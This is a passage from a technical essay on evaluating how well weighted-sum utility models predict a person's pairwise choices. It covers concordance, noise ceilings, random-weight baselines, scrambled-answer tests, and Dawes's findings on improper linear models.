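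*Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (Hartman and Richards, 2026) describes a 2013 method that smooths the count itself by replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a steep logistic curve. The smoothed count stays close to the real one, and a computer can follow its slope, but it may have several peaks. An analyst who cares about concordance can reasonably start from the logistic fit, try to improve the count from there, and report how much it improved.

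### Concordance and correlation

Many studies report a correlation between a model's scores and a person's ratings instead of a concordance. One can convert between them if the two score differences, the model's and the person's, are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation $r$:

$$C=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

To see why, write the model's difference as $X$ and the person's as $rX+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are independent standard normal variables. The point $(X,Y)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Each difference changes sign along a line through the origin, and the two lines meet at an angle of $\arccos r$. The signs disagree when the point lies in either of the two wedges with that angle, which happens with probability $\arccos(r)/\pi$. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) credits the equivalent formula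 for tau, $\tau=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, to Richard Greiner in 1909.

| Correlation | Share of variance explained | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.95 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the model gets about one comparison in seven wrong, and at 0.99 it still gets about one in 22 wrong. Many random pairs are near-ties, which a small error in the scores can reverse.

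The formula is only a guide when the data aren't normal. Stretching either scale without changing the order of the scores can change their correlation but not their concordance. *On eigenvalues of a high-dimensional Kendall's rank correlation matrix with dependence* (2021) notes that the formula therefore also holds for any scores that such stretching would make jointly normal, if $r$ is the correlation after stretching.

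### Held-out comparisons and the noise ceiling

Weights that fit known comparisons well may do badly on new ones. Suppose an analyst has seen only A, B and D. Any weight below 0.286 on the first attribute orders all three pairs correctly, for a concordance of 1. When the analyst adds C, the same weights put it above both A and B and get only one of its three comparisons right, so the concordance on the new comparisons is 1/3.

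The standard remedy is to set some data aside. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the common version, in which the analyst splits the data into $K$ parts, fits the model to all but one, tests it on the part left out and averages the results over all $K$ choices. With preferences, a comparison that is left out can test nothing because it follows from comparisons in the training data. For example, any utility that puts B above A and A above C must also put B above C. Leaving out all comparisons that involve certain options is a harder and more informative test.

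Even a perfect model of a person would miss some held-out answers, because people contradict themselves. The noise ceiling is the highest concordance that any model could be expected to reach, given these contradictions. To estimate it, one can ask the same questions twice. Suppose the person gives their usual answer with probability $p$ on every comparison, and the two answers are independent. They then agree with probability $R=p^2+(1-p)^2$, and no model can expect to be right more often than $p$. Solving for $p$ gives

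$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}.$$

Someone who repeats 82% of their answers would have a ceiling of 90% if they were equally sure of every comparison. People are usually surer of some comparisons than of others, which lowers the ceiling. In the extreme case, a person is certain about 64% of the pairs and flips a coin on the other 36%. Their answers still agree 82% of the time, but the ceiling is also 82%. An agreement rate of 82% therefore only places the ceiling between 82% and 90%, and asking each question more than twice would narrow the range. If people remember their first answers, $R$ will be too high, and so will the estimated ceiling.

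A model that falls short of the ceiling may have the wrong form or the wrong attributes. In Liang's example, a person values a gamble differently depending on how it is presented, so no model that uses only the prizes and odds can predict every answer. Better predictions would then require measuring more attributes, not a cleverer formula. To tell which problem a model has, one can fit a very flexible machine-learning model to the same attributes and compare how well the two fit.

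Suppose a weighted sum of attributes predicts 80% of held-out comparisons correctly, a flexible model predicts 86%, and repeated questions put the ceiling at 90%. Of the weighted sum's 20 points of error, 10 are noise. Another 6 come from the linear form, because the flexible model recovers them from the same attributes. The last 4 could come from unmeasured attributes, too little data for the flexible model, or cyclic preferences, which keep every utility function below the ceiling.

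Economists express the part due to the model's form as a ratio. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls the lowest error that any rule could reach with the given features the irreducible error, and defines completeness as

$$\frac{\text{baseline error}-\text{model error}}{\text{baseline error}-\text{irreducible error}}.$$

If the baseline is a coin flip and the flexible model's 14% stands in for the irreducible error, the weighted sum in the example has a completeness of $(50-20)/(50-14)$, or 83%. A stricter baseline, such as random weights, would give a lower figure. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out that the analyst needs to estimate both the irreducible error and the model's error on held-out data. Otherwise the flexible model can memorise the noise, and the weighted sum will look less complete than it is. Liang reports that standard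 economic models were nearly complete in several laboratory settings, including people's valuations of simple gambles.

### What a concordance figure leaves out

Concordance gives every error the same weight, regardless of where it falls in the ranking. If a person ranks four options D, B, A, C, a model that ranks them B, D, A, C and one that ranks them D, B, C, A each agree with the person on five of the six comparisons. Choosing the first model's top option gives the person B instead of D, while the second model's only mistake is about the two worst options. Errors at the top matter far more than other errors when the goal is to pick the best option, especially if a computer will search thousands of options for the highest score.

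Concordance also ignores how much the utilities of two options differ. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) calls a ranking $\varepsilon$-accurate if it reverses only pairs whose utilities differ by less than $\varepsilon$. If the weaker attribute measures how much each option is worth to the person, ranking B above D reverses a difference of 6, and ranking C above A reverses a difference of 1. With $\varepsilon=2$, only the model that ranks C above A is $\varepsilon$-accurate. The drawback is that a preference ordering doesn't contain the sizes of these differences, so the analyst has to get them from other data, such as how much people would pay or how often they change their minds.

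Concordance also depends on the score gaps in the pairs being compared. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model describes a person exactly. It will be right 88% of the time when two scores differ by 2, and 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. If half of the comparisons have each gap, its expected concordance is 72%. If nine in ten have the smaller gap, it is 58%, although the model is just as good. Hartman and Richards make this criticism of the C-index in medicine, where patients with almost equal risk often make up most of the pairs and adding a useful predictor may barely change the index. They recommend estimating how the chance of a correct ordering rises with the score gap. Plotting the same curve for preferences would show whether a weighted sum fails mainly on pairs with similar scores or also on pairs that it scores far apart.

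A small difference between two medical treatments may matter more than a large one between two restaurants. An analyst who can say how serious each error would be can give each comparison a weight $s_k$ and report the correctly ordered share of the total weight. This may change which attribute weights fit best. If the choice between A and B matters three times as much as each of the other five comparisons, a utility function that puts more than 0.625 of its weight on the first attribute scores 5 out of 8, while one that puts less than 0.286 on it scores 6.

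## Random linear utilities as a yardstick

A best linear concordance of 5/6 means little if almost any weights would do nearly as well. An analyst can check this by drawing weights at random and measuring how often the resulting utilities agree with the person's preferences. There is no standard statistic for this comparison, but its parts are in regular use. Decision analysts draw random weights when nobody knows the right ones, and statisticians routinely refit their models to simulated or scrambled data.

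### The random-weight baseline

The random-weight baseline is the average concordance of random linear utilities with the person's comparisons. To estimate it, an analyst picks a distribution for the weights, draws one set, ranks the options by the weighted sum and records the share of comparisons that come out right. The baseline is the average of that share over several thousand draws. (With two attributes one can calculate it exactly.)

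If the distribution of the weights is symmetric about zero, the baseline is always 1/2, the same as a coin flip. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses every comparison, so a set of weights that gets 70% right has an equally likely opposite that gets 30% right.

Non-negative weights usually give a higher baseline, because positive weights always rank a dominating option first and most people do too. If the attributes are independent, one of two random options dominates the other with probability $2^{1-d}$, which is 1/2 for two attributes, 1/4 for three and 1/512 for ten. If random weights match half of the person's other choices, the pairs with a dominating option raise the baseline to 0.75 with two attributes and 0.625 with three, but only to 0.501 with ten.

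In the running example, let $w_1$ be uniform between 0 and 1 and let $w_2=1-w_1$. Each of the person's preferences then has a definite chance of agreeing with a random utility:

| Person's preference | Weights that agree | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | $w_1$ below 0.286 | 0.286 |
| A over C | $w_1$ above 0.467 | 0.533 |
| B over C | $w_1$ above 0.625 | 0.375 |
| D over A, over B and over C | any | 1 each |

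The first three probabilities average 0.398, so without D the baseline is below the 0.5 expected from a coin flip. This is because the person likes B, a balanced option that weighted sums tend to rank low. Including D adds three probabilities of 1, which raises the average to 0.699. The best linear concordance is 0.667 without D and 0.833 with it.

Decision analysts call these probabilities pairwise winning indices. They belong to stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), a family of methods for decisions in which the weights are uncertain or unknown. Lahdelma and Salminen (2001), in *SMAA-2*, describe the idea as exploring the possible weights to find the valuations that would make each option preferred. The analyst repeatedly draws weights and ranks the options, much as for the baseline. The aggregation rule can take many forms, but *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability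 Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) notes that the linear form is the most common in SMAA-2.

SMAA also computes how often each option takes each rank. D always comes first. A comes second in 53% of draws and C in the other 47%, so B never comes second. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) describes two ways to turn these frequencies into a single ranking. One sorts the options by their average rank, which is 1 for D, 2.75 for A, 2.91 for C and 3.34 for B. This puts B last, although the person ranks it second.

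SMAA also computes an option's central weight vector, the average of all the weights that rank it first. If D is unavailable, A's central vector puts 0.73 of the weight on the first attribute and C's puts 0.23. A decision maker can then judge which vector better matches their own priorities. B has no central vector, because no non-negative weights make it the only top-ranked option.

SMAA describes the options and needs no answers from the person. The baseline uses the same draws to measure how easy the person's preferences are to match, by averaging the pairwise winning indices of the options they preferred.

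### Adjusted concordance

Adjusted concordance is the share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score that the best weights cover:

$$C_{\text{adj}}=\frac{C_{\text{best}}-C_{\text{random}}}{1-C_{\text{random}}}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the best weights do no better than random weights do on average. In the example it is $(0.667-0.398)/(1-0.398)=0.446$ without D. With D it is $(0.833-0.699)/(1-0.699)$, which is also 0.446.

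The two figures match because free pairs cancel. Suppose a share $f$ of the comparisons are free, meaning that all permitted weights get them right, and let $C'_{\text{best}}$ and $C'_{\text{random}}$ be the two concordances on the rest. Then

$$C_{\text{best}}=f+(1-f)\,C'_{\text{best}},\qquad C_{\text{random}}=f+(1-f)\,C'_{\text{random}}.$$

Subtracting gives $(1-f)(C'_{\text{best}}-C'_{\text{random}})$ for the numerator and $(1-f)(1-C'_{\text{random}})$ for the denominator, so the factor $1-f$ cancels. An analyst can therefore raise the raw concordance as far as desired by adding obvious choices to a questionnaire, but the adjusted figure doesn't change. The factor cancels only if the person chooses the dominating option. If they reject it, no positive weights can match their choice, and the adjusted figure falls.

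The formula has the same structure as economists' completeness ratio, with random weights as the baseline and an irreducible error of zero. If repeated questions indicate a noise ceiling of 0.9, it is fairer to replace the 1 in the denominator with 0.9 and measure both concordances on held-out answers.

The adjustment can make a considerable difference. Suppose the options are spread evenly over a square, with both attributes between 0 and 1, and the person again judges each option by its weaker attribute. An equal-weight sum agrees with this person on 5/6 of all pairs. In half of all pairs, one option dominates the other, and any sum with positive weights ranks them correctly. In the other half, the person always prefers the option that doesn't have the lowest of the four attribute levels. A third of the time, that option also has the highest level, and the sum agrees. Otherwise, the losing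 option has both the lowest and the highest level, and the sum agrees only half the time. The sum therefore agrees on $\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23$ of the pairs without dominance.

Random weights, with $w_1$ again uniform, get 59% of those pairs right and 80% of all pairs. Equal weights are the best possible here, so the adjusted concordance is only 0.19. A weighted sum can predict 83% of this person's choices, but almost any positive weights would predict nearly as many.

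### How far random utilities agree with one another

The baseline depends on one person's answers. The rate at which two random linear utilities agree is also useful because it shows how much disagreement the options allow.

*Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) provides a suitable measure, probabilistic distance. This is the chance that two people rank a randomly chosen pair of options differently, so without ties it is one minus the concordance. In the paper's example, Xaviera ranks a blues pub first, then a film, then a basketball game. Yvette ranks the game first, then the pub, then the film. They agree on only one of the three pairs, the pub over the film, so their distance is 2/3. Zelda's ranking is the reverse of Xaviera's, so their distance is 1. Spearman's footrule, an older measure that adds up how far each option moves between two rankings, puts Yvette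 and Zelda equally far from Xaviera.

Ha and Haddawy wanted to fill the gaps in a new user's preferences using those of the most similar earlier user. They prove that their distance between preferences obeys the triangle inequality. So if two people disagree on 10% of pairs and a weighted sum has a concordance of 95% with one of them, it must have a concordance of at least 85% with the other.

Suppose two linear utilities share the same two attributes, the differences between options point evenly in all directions, and the direction of each weight vector is drawn independently and uniformly from the quarter circle where both weights are positive. If the weight vectors are an angle $\theta$ apart, the utilities disagree on a share $\theta/180°$ of pairs, by the same wedge argument that links concordance to correlation. Two random points on a 90-degree arc are 30 degrees apart on average, so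 the utilities disagree on an average of 1/6 of pairs and agree on 5/6.

Half of the pairs involve dominance. Two random linear utilities agree on all of these pairs and on 2/3 of the rest, which is about 83% overall. A weighted sum that matches someone's choices 83% of the time may therefore be no closer to that person's preferences than two arbitrary weighted sums are to each other.

With many attributes hardly any option dominates another, but random utilities still agree more often than not because all their weights are positive. If each weight is an independent draw $w$, the cosine of the angle between two long weight vectors approaches

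$$\cos\theta=\frac{(E[w])^2}{E[w^2]}.$$

For weights uniform between 0 and 1, this is $\tfrac14\div\tfrac13=\tfrac34$. The angle is about 41 degrees and the agreement 77%. Other distributions give somewhat different figures:

| How the weights are drawn | Agreement, two attributes | Agreement, very many attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Directions uniform over all positive ones | 0.83 | 0.72 |
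| Uniform over positive weights that sum to one | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Directions uniform over all signs | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These figures assume evenly spread differences, but real attributes are often correlated. If larger flats also have better kitchens and quieter streets, nearly all positive weights will rank the flats alike. If every advantage comes with a disadvantage, because nobody builds or buys dominated flats, random utilities will disagree much more. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) suggests a quick check, which is to rank all the options by each attribute and count the pairs that two attributes put in opposite orders. With two attributes, that count is the largest number of pairs on which any two utilities with positive weights can disagree. The two attributes rank A, B and C in opposite orders, so knowing that the weights are positive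 doesn't settle the order of any pair.

Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013), in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, extend the distance to people who have revealed only some of their preferences by averaging it over all the utility functions that fit what each person has said. If the analyst knows each attribute's curve but nothing about the weights except that they aren't negative, this average is the disagreement between two random additive utilities. Even two people with identical answers are some distance apart, since they may differ about everything they haven't been asked. Ha and colleagues also warn that choosing which options to include when averaging over pairs is subtle. It is subtle for the baseline too, because the choice of options determines how many pairs are hard.

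### Units and weight distributions

Changing an attribute's units doesn't affect the best linear concordance, because a change in the weight can offset it, but it does affect the baseline. For example, multiplying the first attribute by ten makes A (90, 2), B (40, 4) and C (10, 9). If $w_1$ is still drawn uniformly, most of the resulting utilities rank the options mainly by the first attribute. The baseline without D rises from 0.398 to 0.605, and adjusted concordance falls from 0.446 to 0.156, although neither the person nor the options have changed.

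An analyst should therefore put the attributes on comparable scales before drawing weights. A common choice is to score each attribute from 0 at its lowest level among the options to 1 at its highest. For A, B and C, this gives a baseline of 0.386 and an adjusted concordance of 0.457. Adding D widens both ranges slightly and changes the adjusted figure to 0.456. The free pairs cancel exactly only if the scale stays fixed, so it is safer to base the ranges on plausible values than on the sampled options. Otherwise, one extremely expensive flat could compress the other prices into a small part of the scale, and price would then have little effect on how a random utility ranks the other flats.

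The distribution of the weights also matters. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023) note in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* that SMAA's results depend on it, and that many studies use a uniform distribution when there is no information about preferences. But there is more than one way to interpret "uniform". One is to draw evenly from all sets of $d$ weights that sum to one, which can be done by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at $d-1$ uniformly random points and using the lengths of the pieces. Ha and colleagues give this method for drawing random probabilities. Drawing each weight uniformly between 0 and 1 and dividing by the total produces more sets of nearly equal weights than an even draw would.

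In the example with the original units and without D, these choices make a modest difference. What the analyst assumes about which attribute matters more makes a much larger one:

| Distribution of the weights | Baseline | Best | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over weights that sum to one | 0.398 | 0.667 | 0.446 |
| Direction uniform over the quarter circle | 0.376 | 0.667 | 0.466 |
| Each weight uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.354 | 0.667 | 0.484 |
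| First attribute has the larger weight | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.200 |
| Second attribute has the larger weight | 0.213 | 0.333 | 0.153 |

(In the last two rows, $w_1$ is uniform over its half of the range, and only those weights count towards the best fit.)

Medical analysts face the same choice. IMI PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)*, from a European project on drug safety, describes a comparison of the benefits and risks of the weight-loss drug rimonabant in three cases: no information about the weights, a known range for each weight, and a known order of importance. A baseline that uses known ranges or an order of importance is more demanding, because the best weights must beat other sensible weights and not just arbitrary ones.

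However, the information must not come from the answers being tested. Arcidiacono and colleagues propose methods that infer the distribution of weights from the person's own comparisons, giving more probability to weights close to a set that fits those comparisons. This is sensible for recommending an option, but using it as a baseline would be circular, because the baseline would already be partly fitted to the same answers.

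### Simulated people with linear preferences

When a weighted sum predicts someone's held-out choices poorly, the person's preferences may not be linear. But the fitting method may also have failed, or there may have been too few comparisons. A positive control can tell these apart by running the same analysis on simulated people whose preferences are linear by construction:

1. Keep the options and comparisons that the real person saw.
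2. Draw random weights and answer every comparison by the weighted sum, with about as many mistakes as the real person makes.
3. Fit the model to these answers exactly as for the real person, and record its concordance on held-out comparisons.
4. Repeat with a few hundred sets of weights.

Suppose the real person's held-out concordance is 0.80. If the simulated people average 0.92, the linear form probably causes the gap. If they also average 0.80, the analyst can't distinguish this person from a linear one without more comparisons or a better method of fitting.

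The criterion for recovering a simulated person's utility function depends on the purpose. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) separates errors in predicted comparisons from errors in the weights. Suppose a simulated person puts 0.7 of the weight on the first attribute and has compared only A, B and C. A fitted weight of 0.95 predicts all three comparisons correctly but badly misstates how much the person cares about the second attribute. Errors in predicted comparisons are the ones that matter for a concordance study, but an analyst who wants to interpret the weights has to check the errors in the weights.

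The paper also scores predictions against the simulated people's true utility, without the random mistakes. A perfect model scores 100% on that measure, but its expected score against the recorded answers is only the noise ceiling. Nobody can observe a real person's true utility, so comparing real and simulated people requires using recorded answers for both.

Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, ran a much broader simulation of this kind. Their simulated people followed five rules:

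- a weighted sum of the attributes
- a weighted sum of curved attributes
- a rule based on each attribute's distance from an ideal level
- a rule that decides by the most important attribute on which the options differ noticeably
- an accumulator model, in which evidence for each option builds up over time

Cao and colleagues fitted four methods to the simulated choices, from logistic regression to flexible machine-learning models, and tested them on 1,500 new pairs each time. In one experiment, they gave people four attributes and varied the number of training pairs from 10 to 100. In another, they used 300 training pairs and varied the number of attributes from 2 to 15. More training pairs improved performance by 6% to 96%, depending on the rule and the method.

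The flexible methods generally beat logistic regression for all five rules. This is odd for the simulated people with linear utilities, because logistic regression has the right form for them. The noise formula may be the reason. As printed, it multiplies the odds of choosing the left-hand option by a constant, whereas the usual formula multiplies the difference in utility. With the constant at 10, as in both of those experiments, a simulated person would pick the left one of two equally good options 91% of the time. If the simulations used the formula as printed, a method could do well largely by learning to guess "left", which a logistic regression without an intercept couldn't learn.

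Simulating people whose preferences aren't linear is also useful for checking whether the analysis can detect them. If options are spread evenly over a square, the best weighted sum orders every pair correctly for a linear person who makes no mistakes, and 5/6 of pairs for someone who judges each option by its weaker attribute. If the questionnaire leaves out dominated pairs, the weighted sum still orders every pair correctly for the first person, but only 2/3 for the second. This doubles the gap, so the same number of answers distinguishes the two much more reliably.

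### Scrambled answers

An analysis that passes a positive control, by finding linear preferences where they exist, may also find them where they don't. Scrambled answers test for this. For each comparison, the analyst flips a coin to decide which option the person "preferred", then fits the weights again and records the best concordance. After many repetitions, the analyst compares the real person's best concordance with those from the scrambled data. If a large share of the scrambled data sets do as well, the fit is no evidence of a linear preference.

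For perfect fits, one can calculate the answer. Cover counted the answer patterns that a weighted sum can produce, as well as the rankings. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report from 1964, he considers $N$ points that each get a plus or a minus, which here are $N$ differences between options and the person's answers. His count, best known from a paper of 1965, assumes that the differences are in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. The share of the $2^N$ possible patterns that $d$ free weights can fit perfectly is then

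$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof. It adds one comparison to the first $N$. Every pattern that was already attainable can be extended with at least one answer to the new comparison. It can be extended with both answers if some weights that fit the old pattern make the new pair exactly tied, because a tiny change in those weights can then tip the tie either way. Requiring a tie leaves one fewer free weight, so the number of patterns that allow both answers is the count for $N$ comparisons and $d-1$ weights. Repeating the step gives the formula. Cover and Efron trace the result to the geometer Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826.

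The formula is also the chance of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With $N=2d$ comparisons there are $2d-1$ tosses, and "at most $d-1$ heads" is exactly as likely as "at most $d-1$ tails", so the share is one half. For ten free weights the shares are:

| Comparisons | Share of answer patterns that fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 3% |
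| 40 | 0.05% |

An analyst who fits ten free weights to twenty answers and gets every one right has learned very little, since ten weights would also perfectly fit twenty answers chosen by coin flips half the time. A perfect fit to forty answers would be strong evidence. These numbers assume that weights can be positive or negative, and non-negative weights fit fewer patterns.

Even when no weights fit a pattern of answers perfectly, some may come close. With two free weights and four comparisons, eight of the sixteen possible patterns can be fit perfectly, and the best weights match three of the four answers in each of the other eight. Coin-flip answers therefore have an average best concordance of 0.875. For this reason, a repeated simulation is more useful than the formula when the real fit is good but not perfect.

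The analyst also has to decide whether to scramble single answers or whole rankings. Scrambling single answers can produce cyclic preferences, which no utility function fits. If the real person gave a consistent ranking, this makes the test too easy to pass. With two free weights, a weighted sum can produce 12 patterns of answers to the six comparisons among A, B, C and D. That is 19% of the 64 possible patterns, but half of the 24 possible rankings. If the person ranked a list of options, the analyst should therefore shuffle the ranking. Cover's count of answer patterns suits comparisons between separate pairs. With three or more attributes, it doesn't apply to all the comparisons among a few options, because the differences between any three options lie in a plane and so aren't in general position.

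In the running example, positive weights perfectly reproduce four of the six possible rankings of A, B and C, and get two of the three comparisons right in each of the others. A shuffled ranking therefore has an average best concordance of 0.889. The person's best concordance of 0.667 is the lowest possible for any ranking of these options, even though the adjusted concordance of 0.446 looks like a partial success. Adjusted concordance compares the best weights with average ones, and the best of many weights will beat the average even on meaningless answers. With $w_1$ uniform, shuffled rankings have a mean adjusted concordance of 0.82.

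Held-out answers avoid most of this problem, because weights fitted to coin flips predict new coin flips correctly only half the time. But even if a person's preferences really are linear, a perfect fit to the training answers can leave many new comparisons undetermined. Cover calls a new case ambiguous if some weights that fit all the earlier answers put it on one side and others put it on the other. By his counts, if all attainable patterns are equally likely, fitting ten weights to twenty answers leaves 65% of new comparisons ambiguous, and fitting them to forty still leaves 28%.

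## Why weighted sums often predict choices well

Weighted sums often predict well even when the weights are chosen with little care, as psychologists discovered while comparing experts with formulas. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls a linear model proper if its weights are the ones that best fit the outcome, and improper if they are chosen any other way, such as by intuition, at random or by weighting everything equally.

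In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared both kinds of model with human judges on five tasks:

- 29 clinical psychologists judged from 11 personality-test scores whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic.
- 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings.
- 41 students at the University of Oregon made the same predictions about the same graduate students.
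- An Oregon admissions committee rated applicants, whom the faculty rated again some years later. The models used three measures from the applications.
- Laboratory subjects estimated the value of ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and greyness.

For the random models, Dawes and Corrigan scaled each measure to the same spread, reversed it if necessary so that higher values went with higher outcomes, and drew ten thousand sets of positive weights per task. This is much like calculating a random-weight baseline. All the figures are correlations with the true outcome:

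| Task | Judges | Linear models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
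| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges on every task, and equal weights did better still. Averaging many random formulas gives equal weights. When predictors all correlate positively with the outcome, their average is generally better than a typical one of them because their errors partly cancel. The five rows are weaker evidence than they appear, because two of them cover the same 90 students and the committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 people.

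### Predicting the judge or the outcome

The table compares predictions with what happened to the patients and students, so it does not show how well a weighted sum reproduces a judge's opinions. A model of a judge can even predict outcomes more accurately by disagreeing with the judge, but when a model is meant to predict someone's preferences, every disagreement with them is an error.

The table does allow a rough estimate of the agreement between judges and their models. If a judge's departures from their own linear model have nothing to do with the outcome, then

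$$r_{\text{judge, outcome}} = r_{\text{judge, model}}\times r_{\text{model, outcome}}.$$

Dividing the first column of figures by the second gives correlations between judge and model of 0.66 to 0.94. For normal data, these correspond to concordances of about 0.73 to 0.89. The true figures are lower if the judges' departures from the model reflect some real insight.

Psychologists use the term "bootstrapping" for replacing a judge with a linear model of that judge. In the Illinois study, the models of all 80 judges predicted grades better than the judges did. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted bankruptcies. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. Lewis Goldberg reversed this result by transforming several financial ratios that had very skewed distributions and refitting the models, after which 72% of the models beat their officers.

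Dawes originally explained bootstrapping by saying that a model keeps the judge's valid principles and removes the effects of headaches, boredom and the previous case. He withdrew that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) after seeing the results for random weights. If random weights predict as well as an expert's, the expert may contribute little more than knowing which attributes to use and whether more or less of each is better.

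A weighted sum can still depend on experts to supply its inputs. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

### Attributes on which more is always better

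Weighted sums predict choices well when more of each attribute is better regardless of the levels of the others. Dawes and Leonard Rorer simulated various nonlinear rules with this property and found that linear approximations fitted them closely. In the ellipse task, for example, the experimenters calculated each value as $ij+jk+ik$, where $i$, $j$ and $k$ are the three attributes. Every term in this formula multiplies two attributes, yet an equal-weight sum has a correlation of 0.97 with it.

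The person who judges options by their weaker attribute also has this property, apart from some ties. One can write the weaker attribute as

$$\min(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}.$$

The first term is an equal-weight sum. If options are spread evenly over a square, the two terms are uncorrelated and the first has three times the variance of the second. The sum therefore explains 75% of the variance in this person's scores, even though the person doesn't compute them by adding.

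Some attributes, such as room temperature, are best at a middle level. An analyst can often handle these by measuring the distance from that level instead.

### Positively correlated attributes

When good features go together, different weights give similar rankings. To see how similar, take two attributes $X$ and $Y$ with equal spread and correlation $r$. One person scores options by $X+2Y$ and another by $2X+Y$. The correlation between their scores is

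$$\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}.$$

For normally distributed attributes, this gives:

| Correlation between the attributes | Correlation between the scores | Pairs ordered the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 67% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.9 | −0.36 | 38% |

The effect is stronger with more attributes, as the statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938. If every pair of attributes has correlation $r$, the covariance of two sums with weights $v$ and $w$ is

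$$(1-r)\sum_i v_iw_i+r\Big(\sum_i v_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big).$$

The second term depends only on the total of each set of weights. It grows with the square of the number of attributes, while the first grows only in proportion to that number. Suppose ten attributes correlate with one another at 0.5, and one person gives double weight to five of them while another gives double weight to the other five. Their scores correlate at 0.98, compared with 0.93 if there are only two attributes and each person doubles the weight of a different one.

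Einhorn and Hogarth worked out in 1975 how badly equal weights can do when every pair of the $k$ attributes has the same correlation $r$. The worst case is a person who cares about only one attribute. The squared correlation between the equally weighted sum and that person's utility is then $(1+(k-1)r)/k$. For four attributes with correlations of 0.5, the equally weighted sum has a correlation of at least 0.79 with a sum that uses any other non-negative weights.

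### The flat maximum

Weights close to the best ones give almost the same accuracy, which Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards called a flat maximum. For uncorrelated attributes with a variance of one, an error of $e_i$ in each weight reduces the explained share of variance by $\sum_i e_i^2$. An error of 0.1 in one weight therefore reduces it by only one percentage point.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, used this to defend equal weights. Suppose the true weights could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and the analyst sets them all to 0.5. The expected loss is 1/48 of the variance per attribute, or about 6% for three attributes. (Wainer gives half that figure, because the integral in the proof leaves out the density of the uniform distribution.)

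The maximum is less flat for concordance, the share of pairs ordered correctly, than for correlation. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) gives an example with four uncorrelated attributes and true weights of 0.40, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18. Equal weights produce scores that have a correlation of 0.944 with the true scores, but if the attributes are normally distributed, they misorder 11% of pairs. As the angle between two weight vectors grows from zero, the correlation at first falls with the square of the angle, while the share of misordered pairs rises in proportion to the angle.

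Noise also makes concordance, the share of pairs ordered correctly, less sensitive to the choice of weights. If the best weighted sum has a correlation of only 0.6 with the person's judgments, it orders 70.5% of pairs correctly, and an equally weighted sum orders 69.2%. In data that noisy, an analyst would need thousands of comparisons to detect this difference.

Equal weights can even predict new cases better than regression weights, because they don't have to be estimated from data. Dawes suggests that a regression may need 15 or 20 observations per attribute to outperform them. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love relate such successes to Bayesian inference, in which a strong prior assumption can make up for limited data.

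### Noise that hides curvature

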